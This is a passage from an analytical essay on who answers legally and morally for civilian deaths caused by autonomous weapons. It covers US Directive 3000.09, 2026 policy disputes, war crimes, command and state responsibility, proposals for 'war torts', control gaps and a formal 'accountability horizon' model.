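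People chose the target in Kabul, so the machine's autonomy can't explain why nobody was punished. The case is awkward for supporters of accountability because even an investigation led to no penalties. It is only one case, and if nobody was at fault, sparing those involved may have been fair. But an officer can lose a command without breaking the law, and the military was judging itself.

Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that the US military justice system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts of their actions and that commanders decided which cases went to trial. Good records could reduce the reliance on soldiers' accounts, but a commander who doesn't want a trial could still ignore them. Chomanski expects little outside pressure either, since voters and elected officials know little about military affairs and few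 reporters cover the Pentagon full-time.

Chomanski fears that real penalties would create the opposite problem, with officers leaving autonomous weapons unused when they could save lives. Officials get blamed for harm from what they approve, but seldom for harm from delay. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. As military evidence, Chomanski cites two international lawyers who wrote that United Nations peacekeepers fear penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

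The comparison with medicine is limited because withholding a useful drug harms patients, while an officer who holds her fire when in doubt is often doing what the law requires. But caution leads to deaths where the weapon would have protected people, for example by shooting down rockets aimed at a town. An army could correct for this by making officers explain decisions not to use such a weapon as well as decisions to use it. That would not address leniency, which is the more serious of Chomanski's objections because it suggests that armies will excuse the carelessness that accountability is supposed to deter.

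### What US policy requires

The United States wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The version now known to the public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and is usually called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises its main requirements:

- The design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapon.
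- Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.
- A change in how the system operates, for example through machine learning, requires new tests.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily.
- Three senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the review before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

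Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

The directive combines limits with accountability, though commanders set most of the limits. It does not require a human to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise the required judgement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The captain on her stretch of coast could meet this requirement. A less careful officer might too, depending on the meaning of "appropriate", which the US government has deliberately kept flexible. The senior reviews identify who approved a weapon, but not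 who must explain a particular bad strike.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the policy every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. A newer text may since have replaced the 2023 requirements. If so, the defense secretary must by law notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days and explain the change. Congress also requires notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

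US policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons. Some press coverage has described this as a change made in March 2026, but the policy is older. *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says the Trump administration announced it that month, though the announcement probably never happened. Almost the same words appear in a primer updated on 26 March by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, not the administration. The sentence was already in the service's *Defense Primer* (2021) and in its January 2025 edition, published before Trump returned to office. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, made a similar point to reporters in Breaking Defense (2023), explaining that the directive banned no particular weapon.

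In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require it.

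The Pentagon had a similar disagreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, at its own discretion. Anthropic refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and its chief executive argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

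Congress may write some of its own rules for autonomous weapons. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying these weapons. A Senate panel has approved draft rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through the full Congress as uncertain. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that its planners now have deadlines, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

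Some weapons could quickly become fully autonomous. Tan points out that the US military already fields weapons that could act fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because policy alone keeps a person choosing the targets. The military could remove that person with a new order, without re-engineering the weapons.

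## Making someone answer in law

If an army did remove that person and the weapon then killed civilians, their families would want to know whom a court could punish and who would have to pay, which depends heavily on the facts. Suppose a captain launches the munition from the earlier invented example, which searches farmland for armoured vehicles to attack. She sets the tight limits of four square kilometres and 30 minutes, knowing that they leave a 1.6% chance of at least one wrongful attack. She has checked recent images of the roads and followed every instruction. Ten minutes later, within both limits, the munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills 12 civilians. Its makers tested it properly, and nobody has tampered with it.

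### Whether the captain committed a crime

A war crime requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the accused must generally have acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a death if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The captain meant to destroy armoured vehicles, and an outcome with a 1.6% chance does not occur in the ordinary course of events.

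Other courts have accepted less. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for some war crimes, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, takes intent or recklessness to be the usual standard. The Rome Statute's wording seems stricter, since knowing that a death may occur is less than knowing that it will. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study, report that the dispute is unresolved and that unpredictable weapons have revived it. It would affect some captains and not others:

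| What the captain does | Intent and knowledge required | Recklessness enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the munition to attack buses | Guilty | Guilty |
| Accepts a 33% risk of a wrongful attack to destroy one unimportant vehicle | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Forgets to check the roads | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Takes every precaution and accepts a 1.6% risk | Not guilty | Not guilty |

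The last row needs explaining. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I describes a reckless person as someone who accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Read literally, that definition covers the careful captain, who knew about the 1.6% and launched anyway. But it would also cover almost any officer who fires artillery near a village, even though the law allows attacks that put civilians at some risk. So recklessness has to mean accepting a risk too high for what the officer hoped to gain.

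The captain who forgets to check the roads has broken her duty to take precautions, but Bo and colleagues point out that international law does not make a breach of that duty a crime. According to the ICRC's commentary, such failures deserve at least disciplinary punishment, which her own army would have to impose.

A pilot who took every precaution and still mistook the bus for a troop carrier would not be a war criminal either. Autonomy makes a difference when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Crootof imagines a robot, meant to protect troops, that enters a remote village and kills everyone it meets. A soldier who did this would be a murderer, but the robot has no intentions for a court to judge, and the people who deployed it may have had no reason to expect a massacre. This is the strongest example of what Human Rights Watch, in its 2015 report *Mind the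 Gap*, calls an accountability gap.

Some actual strikes may be easier to prosecute than the one on the bus. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone, which had no link to its operators during the flight, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He argues that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim, and that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for deaths she could not foresee.

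That may be true of the deaths, but deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. If the petrol station was not a military objective, a prosecutor could charge the operators for choosing it as a target without having to prove that they meant to kill anyone.

### The colonel who gave the order

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of a subordinate's crime. She is liable if she has effective control over the subordinate, knows or has reason to know that the subordinate is preparing the crime or has committed it, and fails to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

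The doctrine does not make the colonel who ordered the captain's mission liable, because the captain committed no crime. Treating the munition as the subordinate doesn't help, since a machine without a guilty mind commits no crime either. Human Rights Watch adds that nobody can punish a robot, and that it may attack too quickly for a commander to stop it. The point about speed is weaker than it seems, because a commander can always prevent an attack by not launching the weapon, though she may have no reason to hold it back.

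To find that a commander had notice of a crime, the Yugoslav tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. If the software is identical, the notice should cover all of them. But until the first known error, the commander may have no reason for alarm, and a fleet could make the same mistake several times before anyone hears of it. If the colonel has heard about the bus and orders another launch over the same roads without asking what went wrong, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless herself, and would not need command responsibility.

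A delay between authorising a weapon and its attack can also help a commander claim that she did not know what it would do. Writing about autonomous cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) call this a "temporal displacement" gap. They also warn against arguing that anyone who knows what a weapon can do should have known what it would do. In the *Blaškić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges held that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough for liability. The International Criminal Court might decide differently, because the Rome Statute has a broader test under which military commanders can be liable if they should have known of the crimes in the circumstances.

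The longer the delay, the more it helps the defence. The captain can't plausibly say that she had no idea what traffic her munition would meet within 30 minutes. An officer who leaves a weapon active for three months could truthfully say that, although a prosecutor might ask why she thought three months was acceptable. The delay doesn't change what either of them knew when they authorised the weapon, and a court can examine that.

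Some lawyers want to extend command responsibility to cover machines. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested it might need amending. Geoffrey Corn proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who procure a weapon would answer for what it does. Crootof argues that all such proposals amount to making negligence a crime. An officer would be guilty if she had effective control over an autonomous weapon, had reason to know of its tendency to violate international humanitarian law, and failed to take reasonable measures to stop it.

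There are precedents for prosecuting negligence in war. In 1921 a court in Leipzig convicted a German captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Crootof opposes treating negligence as a war crime. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and the label would lose its force.

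This is too strong. Many states already punish negligent killing, as she acknowledges, and a new offence could be limited to gross negligence, such as ignoring a test report that says the software confuses buses with troop carriers. Her better objection is that it would be hard to justify prosecuting an officer for careless use of an autonomous weapon but not for equally careless use of a mortar. Neither argument matters in the bus case, because the captain and the colonel were not negligent.

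### The engineer and her company

It would be even harder to convict the engineer who trained the recognition software. A war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, and she may have finished her work years before the war began, in a country at peace. Her limited knowledge is another obstacle, since she knew that the software would sometimes make mistakes but not where, when or in whose hands. Finally, helping to commit a crime normally requires that somebody commits one, and the captain did not commit a crime.

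If the engineer had secretly programmed the munition to attack buses, Crootof would consider the case easy to prosecute, though the timing could still cause problems. The law is unclear about cases between deliberate sabotage and honest error. Bo and colleagues say it is hard to tell when the acts of designers, developers or buyers would amount to taking part in a war crime.

The families could try suing the company instead. Human Rights Watch looked mainly at US law, because the United States has a reputation for being unusually friendly to people who sue. Even there, a military contractor is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a danger it knew about. Contractors also have immunity for harm caused in combat.

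If the families got past these defences, they would have to prove that the product was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills a civilian, because IHL permits some incidental civilian deaths and a weapon that works perfectly may cause them.

If the company had known that the software confused buses with troop carriers at dusk and had kept quiet, it would lose the defence based on specifications, but the immunity for combat might still protect it. This possibility is probably the best argument for the company liability that Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants in a new treaty, because a captain cannot take precautions against a fault that nobody has told her about.

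### What the state owes

A state can be responsible without anyone having a guilty mind. It must make reparation when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation, and the conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy doesn't change this rule, because the rule doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine performed the act. Attribution becomes difficult mainly when a state works through a militia or another outside group, because the group's conduct is then attributable only if the state had effective control over the operation.

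The captain, the colonel and the official who approved the munition all act for the state, so the families don't have to choose between them. They must still show that there was a breach. Human Rights Watch thinks that responsibility could be assigned to the user state relatively easily, but this overlooks how hard it can be to establish that an unintended harmful incident breached IHL at all, a problem that Bo and colleagues identify. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and the captain did. If the law requires only proper care, the fact that she took it may protect the state from having to pay, as well as protecting her from conviction.

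Even with a clear breach, the families would need somewhere to bring their claim. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that consent. When Crootof wrote, 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted its jurisdiction as compulsory, and the United States, Russia, China and France did not. National courts usually treat a foreign government as immune. People can sue the US government in its own courts for some wrongs, but not if the claim concerns combat activities or arose abroad.

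In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system, operating in a semi-autonomous mode, misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. Human Rights Watch reports that US courts rejected the relatives' claims against both the government and the maker of the air-defence weapon. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. The families received compensation because their government pursued the claim for years, which many governments would not do.

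Landmines are a closer precedent in one respect, because the ICRC counts them as crude autonomous weapons. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, a claims commission after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines. The commission based Eritrea's responsibility on its decision to lay the mines and on its obligations after the war. It did not accept that this responsibility ended because the mines kept working without human oversight. By the same reasoning, responsibility for the strike on the bus would rest on the decision to launch the munition, provided that the launch itself was unlawful.

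Armies also pay victims without admitting fault. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Such payments can arrive sooner than a court judgment, but recipients have no right to them and the army decides the amount.

### War torts

Crootof wants to replace this patchwork with a duty to pay. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can claim compensation. She proposes "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which a state must pay, alongside war crimes, for which individuals go to prison. A single act could be both. For autonomous weapons, she would make the state strictly liable, so it would pay even if everyone had taken proper care. The state could reduce what it owed only by showing that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

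She gives two main reasons for strict liability. The first is that so many people and so much software are involved that victims could almost never prove who had been careless. The second is that a negligence rule affects only how carefully an army uses a weapon, while strict liability also affects how often. In the earlier example, 1,000 missions under the tight limits led to 16 wrongful attacks. An army that took proper care on every mission would owe nothing under a negligence rule, but would have to pay for all 16 attacks under strict liability.

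Her scheme could begin with a treaty and a special tribunal. Independent prosecutors, whom she calls International Representative Plaintiffs, could sue on behalf of victims who could not afford to sue or whose governments did not want to.

Crootof's scheme may not cover the strike on the bus. She defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL, and the strike may not be one if the captain took every feasible precaution. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault only if the treaty also makes clear that the harm itself is enough. Her wider argument supports such a rule, because she thinks it unjust that civilians bear the losses from lawful attacks, but her definition does not guarantee it.

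Nayak and colleagues propose wording that comes closer, again for cyber weapons. A state would be responsible for harm that an autonomous system caused within the terms of its authorisation, whether or not a human helped choose the target. If the same rule applied to munitions, it would cover the bus. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that it had enough control over the system at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This exception is hard to justify, because if the munition had malfunctioned and hit the bus five kilometres outside its area, the families might get nothing, although they had even less reason to expect an attack there.

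### A price for killing

One objection is that a rich army could treat compensation as a running cost. Crootof herself quotes the lawyer John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Human Rights Watch argues that strict liability would provide compensation but would not express moral judgement, deter anyone or give victims retribution.

Suppose a tribunal awarded $2 million for each wrongful attack. The 16 attacks would cost $32 million, or $32,000 per mission. That would do little to deter an army that hopes to destroy a tank worth several million dollars, but it might encourage the army to make better checks before launch. In the earlier example, such checks reduced the number of civilian vehicles the munition met by three quarters, which would cut the expected payment to $8,000 per mission. The army would have a financial reason to make any check that achieved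 this for less than $24,000 a mission.

Human Rights Watch is wrong to deny that payment can deter, and elsewhere in the same report it accepts that damages can help deter. Its objection still has force when the army would have to give up a valuable attack. The problem is worse if compensation is based on the victim's lost earnings, as it often is in ordinary tort cases, because the army would then pay less for killing poor people.

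Paying for an unlawful act does not make it lawful. A state that has broken international law must also stop the violation, and may have to guarantee that it will not repeat it. Crootof would also keep criminal trials for intentional and reckless killings. The price objection is therefore most serious for harm that breaks no rule, like the deaths on the bus. In such cases the payment would resemble a fee for using the weapon, although under present law the families may receive nothing.

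It is also unclear why states would sign up. Environmental lawyers have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border damage, and few have entered into force. Crootof expects governments to be more willing here, because after a terrible accident the public would demand punishment and courts might stretch criminal law to provide it. The 2021 Kabul strike, after which nobody was punished, suggests governments can withstand more public anger than she supposes.

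### A ban or clearer duties

Human Rights Watch describes many of the same legal difficulties as Bo and colleagues but makes different recommendations. Its report *Mind the Gap* calls for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons whose targeting no human effectively oversees. It rejects limited use because armies would be tempted to break the limits and because any lawful use would allow cases that nobody answers for. Its main concern is personal accountability, so it gives little weight to the prospect that the state will pay.

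The SIPRI study treats state and individual responsibility as complementary, and argues that governments could fix much of the difficulty in establishing responsibility. States have not agreed on what IHL requires of the people who develop and use these weapons, so investigators often cannot tell whether anyone failed to meet those requirements. Bo and colleagues want states to specify who must do what and when, compare how they investigate harmful incidents, and identify technical features that would make responsibility hard to trace. Those features could help states decide which weapons to prohibit.

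A clearer duty would change some outcomes. If a treaty required officers to check the roads in the 15 minutes before launch, and the captain's images were an hour old, the families could show a breach without proving anything about her state of mind. She still wouldn't be a war criminal, but the state would owe reparation. If her images were five minutes old, nobody would have broken the rule, and it wouldn't help the families.

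A ban would prevent that death, if states obeyed it. But the lack of a criminal is a poor reason for a ban in a case like the bus, because there would be no criminal if a pilot made a reasonable mistake either. It is a much better reason in the case of the massacred village, where a human killer would have gone to prison. We can't learn from criminal law how often autonomous weapons would do something like that, rather than make the kind of mistake a careful soldier might make, because that depends on the weapons.

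Malik and colleagues suggest a further duty, owed to a legislature rather than a court. Within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure, a government would have to tell a parliamentary oversight body what the weapon might attack and what collateral effects it foresaw. Members could question the reviewers in closed session. This would make it harder to claim later that nobody had considered the risk. Of the six oversight bodies they examined, in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The captain's munition flies for half an hour, so a notice about each launch could meet the deadline and still arrive more than two days after the deaths. Legislators would therefore have to ask about the weapon before the army first used it.

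## The charge that limits avoid the question of responsibility

A limit that kept the captain's munition away from roads might have saved the 12 people on the bus. If the munition had killed someone in a field instead, the limit would not have told the family who should answer for the death. Critics of limits can make three different complaints about this:

- Limits make wrongful killings rarer, but they don't determine who answers for the ones that still happen.
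- People decide where the limits go, so somebody has to answer for those decisions.
- Arguing about how much a machine may decide hides the human choices that make responsibility unclear.

Supporters of accountability face an objection too, because a killing can be wrong even when someone is ready to take the blame for it.

### The killings that limits do not prevent

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 missions under tight limits still led to 16 wrongful attacks. Some philosophers would call these accidents if the overall risk was tolerable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that a low error rate excuses nobody. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is no less to blame when she does something wrong. They were not writing about treaty limits, but their point applies to an army that answers bereaved families by citing the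 hundreds of missions that went well.

The comparison assumes that the employee did something wrong, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for an attack that happened despite everyone's care. It does show that good average results don't excuse a careless officer, and supporters of limits have no reason to claim otherwise.

Limits also help investigators sort the attacks that remain. If the munition hit something outside its permitted area, either somebody entered the wrong settings or the munition malfunctioned. If it hit something inside the area, investigators can ask whether the captain should have launched it and whether the limit was tight enough. Without a limit, they would have no agreed standard for judging her choice.

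A blunter reply is that preventing a death matters more than explaining it. That is surely right if an army has to choose, since any family would rather have its children alive than a report on how they died. But armies seldom have to choose, and explanations can prevent deaths too. If an inquiry into the first of the 16 attacks found a fault, and fixing it halved the error rate, the fix would prevent about seven of the other 15.

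Limits have nothing to offer the families of people who are killed despite them, so the complaint is true. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how the victims of such harms can make sense of what happened when nobody deserves the blame. It gives an important role to the reactive attitudes, which are responses to other people's conduct, such as resentment. The complaint is a reason to supplement the limits with inquiries and compensation rather than drop them.

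### Who answers for the limit itself

Someone other than the captain or the engineer decided that limits of four square kilometres and 30 minutes were tight enough. In effect, that person accepted 16 wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions when a stricter rule might have allowed eight.

In *Mind the gap*, the philosopher David Gunkel (2017) quotes Matthew Gladden's account of who is responsible if a robot is simply a tool. The producer is responsible for defects in the design and the operator for professional malpractice, while the legislative and licensing bodies that allowed the robot bear political responsibility. Governments that negotiate limits on weapons are in much the same position as those licensing bodies.

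Fixed limits can also give officers an excuse. Gunkel cites the computer scientist Terry Winograd's warning that people who see their job as applying a set of rules correctly commit themselves to the procedure and stop feeling responsible for the result. After a bad strike, the captain could truthfully say that she had stayed within the limits. The people who set them could truthfully reply that they had only fixed an upper bound and relied on her judgement for the rest, so the families would still have no explanation.

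This is the strongest of the three complaints, but supporters of limits can accept it and act on it. A state could require the officials who set a limit to record how many wrongful attacks they expect, why they think that number is acceptable, and when they will review it. If they expected 16 wrongful attacks and 40 occurred, they would have to explain the difference, even if their estimate had been reasonable, and probably tighten the limit.

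Holding anyone accountable for a limit is harder when the limit is in a treaty, because every government can say that the others refused anything stricter. But a treaty that lets a weapon fly for an hour doesn't require any government to use the full hour, so each government can answer for its own decision to go up to the limit.

The charge applies equally to governments that set no limits. They have decided to leave the matter to their commanders, and they should have to explain the deaths that an obvious limit would have prevented.

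### The people behind the machine

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who study the ethics of technology, think that worrying about machines that nobody is responsible for distracts people from more urgent matters. They reply to Matthias in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). They argue that if a responsibility gap ever opens, it will be because people chose to release machines without knowing how they would behave, and chose to do without the social practices that make someone responsible, rather than because the technology is complex.

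They recommend thinking of an autonomous machine as a system that includes the people around it. A hospital robot that finds its own way to patients depends on engineers who test it, managers who check that it fits the hospital's procedures before buying it, and trainers who teach staff to run it. Their duties are easy to overlook if the discussion is only about how clever the robot is.

The word "autonomous" can obscure the role of these people. Some drones are called autonomous because they can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it unaided. Johnson and Noorman point out that this is very different from choosing targets in combat, and that an operator may still have to watch the drone when conditions are abnormal. A ministry that calls the drone autonomous without further detail has not explained what the operator is supposed to do.

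Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, argue that responsibility is best understood as a set of practices, the established ways in which a group works out who owes what to whom and what happens to people who fail. An engineer, for example, accepts certain duties when she takes a job. She learns them from manuals and colleagues, and her managers may reprimand her if she neglects them. After a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from her whole profession. New machines disrupt such practices. When armies adopted drones, pilots had to learn new skills and commanders had to write new procedures. Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014) describes the outcome as a continuing negotiation among the people involved over both how to assign responsibility and what the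 machines should do.

Filler (2026) makes a more recent version of the complaint in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. He thinks that debates about military AI alternate between fear of runaway machines and confidence that faster processing can solve war like an optimisation problem, and that both distract from a more immediate danger.

Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of Matthias, and of diplomats who spend two years debating whether a definition should include the word "identify", but less so as a criticism of limits. A rule that a munition may attack only warships, for one hour, does not depend on any theory of machine autonomy. It sets what officers may order and creates an expectation that others can hold them to, so it is a responsibility practice in Johnson and Noorman's own sense.

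Their account also has a weakness that limits could help repair. Engineers, officers and ministers negotiate who is responsible, but the people living near the target have no part in this. A well-established practice can still be bad, for example if an army always investigates its own strikes and never penalises anyone. Rules agreed with other states would at least give outsiders a standard for criticising such a practice.

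Gunkel is less sure that the answer will always be a human being. He compares three ways of deciding who or what can answer for a machine:

- Treating the machine as a tool keeps all responsibility with people. He worries that this would make developers too cautious, though with weapons their caution would be welcome.
- Giving the machine moral rules, and holding it at least partly accountable, matches the intuition that whatever made the decision should answer for it. But the machine might follow its rules as a bureaucrat does, without understanding what they are for.
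- Spreading responsibility across a network of people and machines fits the way large organisations work, but members of the network can pass the blame to one another.

He gives examples of people passing the blame. At the Nuremberg trials, junior officials said they had only followed orders. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, people at the top of the chain of command blamed a few low-ranking soldiers. The trade in bundled mortgages was so complicated that nobody could identify who was responsible for the 2008 financial crisis.

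No autonomous machine caused the confusion in these cases, which supports Johnson and Noorman's view that organisations can lose track of responsibility without one. Gunkel concludes that even when responsibility is spread across a network, someone has to decide which parts of it to hold accountable. An army that limits target types would still have to make that decision separately.

### Control before blame

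Supporters of limits also make a more ambitious reply, that accountability depends on limits. In a statement to the CCW experts on 4 March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. It welcomed draft measures that would help users understand how their weapons work, because it regards that understanding as part of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly argue that control should prevent unreasonable risks, keep human responsibility from disappearing, and give people somewhere to turn when things go wrong.

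The argument depends on the control condition for blame, which holds that people can be blamed only for what they had some control over. Limits on area and time give the captain some influence over what her munition hits, so they bear on responsibility as much as a court does.

Limits alone don't ensure accountability, because an army can control its weapons tightly and never hold an inquiry. Also, not every limit gives control to the person who will have to answer for the weapon's use. If the manufacturer locks the munition to a 30-minute flight, people on the roads are safer and the captain can better predict what it will do, but she no longer chooses how long it flies. Whoever set the lock should answer for that.

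It also matters what people are supposed to control. Van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control* describes a paradox in which people use technology to control their surroundings and thereby create risks they can hardly control. Autonomous weapons are a good example, since an army may use them to dominate a stretch of coast but gives up some control over each strike. A general's claim to control the coast therefore doesn't show that anyone controlled the attack on the port.

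### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and say that it distracts from the real defect, a control gap. This is a mismatch between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should have, or at least imitate.

The munition that killed two technicians at a civilian port had a lot of causal control, since its own sensors and software determined which radar it hit. But it lacked moral control, because it couldn't respond to the difference between a military radar and a harbour radar. It lacked that ability before the strike, and would have lacked it even if the harbour radar had been switched off and nobody had died.

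The idea of a control gap is useful because engineers can test for one, whereas a responsibility gap appears only after someone has been harmed. It also explains why finding a culprit may leave the main problem unsolved. If the army punished an officer for the strike on the port and used the same munition the next day, the control gap would be unchanged.

But it doesn't favour limits over accountability. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close control gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving people meaningful control over them, safety engineering, and social control. No army can turn a munition into a moral agent. The captain's choice of area would count as human control, and an automatic shut-off as safety engineering. Social control presumably includes laws and penalties, which are the tools of accountability.

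They are also too quick to dismiss the older idea of a responsibility gap. Suppose a munition meets every reasonable standard of control but kills a family anyway, and jamming destroys the record of the strike. There may be no control gap, yet the relatives can't find out what happened or who decided what. Veluwenkamp himself later proposed repairing the concept in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) by dividing it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments, which suggests that part of it was worth keeping.

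### A mathematical case for limits

If accountability became impossible above some level of autonomy, governments that wanted accountability would have to limit autonomy. *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint by Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), claims to prove that such a level exists for groups of people and AI systems that act together. It doesn't discuss a weapon in detail, but its model is general enough to cover one.

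They start with four requirements for assigning responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only someone whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share of the responsibility can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

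The theorem applies only where people and machines form a feedback loop, in which each member influences the next and the last influences the first. The relevant autonomy is x × e, where x is the proportion of a machine's actions that its human supervisor would not have approved, and e is the proportion of the uncertainty about the machine's beliefs that remains when the supervisor's beliefs are known. Λ is the lowest value of x × e among the machines in such loops, and k is the number of members in the smallest loop.

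Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each member can foresee an outcome produced by the loop with a probability of at most 1 − Λ. No member's share can be larger than that, so all the shares together come to at most k(1 − Λ). They need to reach 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/k

This threshold is the accountability horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The paper illustrates it with invented systems:

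| System | Smallest loop | Λ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software that advises doctors | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | Responsibility can be complete |
| Software for financial trading | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | Responsibility can be complete, but only just |
| The same trading software with more autonomy | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 10% belongs to nobody |
| Software that drafts policy for officials | None | Not needed | None | The theorem doesn't apply |

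The proof also assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would want and what it would do by itself, and that the loop settles into a stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is consistent with itself, so it is not evidence about real systems.

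The problem starts with the requirements, which can be impossible to meet even when no machine is involved. Suppose an officer fires a shell that has a 2% chance of hitting a house, and it hits the house. She could foresee this with a probability of 2%, so under the foreseeability rule she can bear at most 2% of the responsibility. Nobody else was involved, but the shares have to add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 100%, which is often false for unlikely harms.

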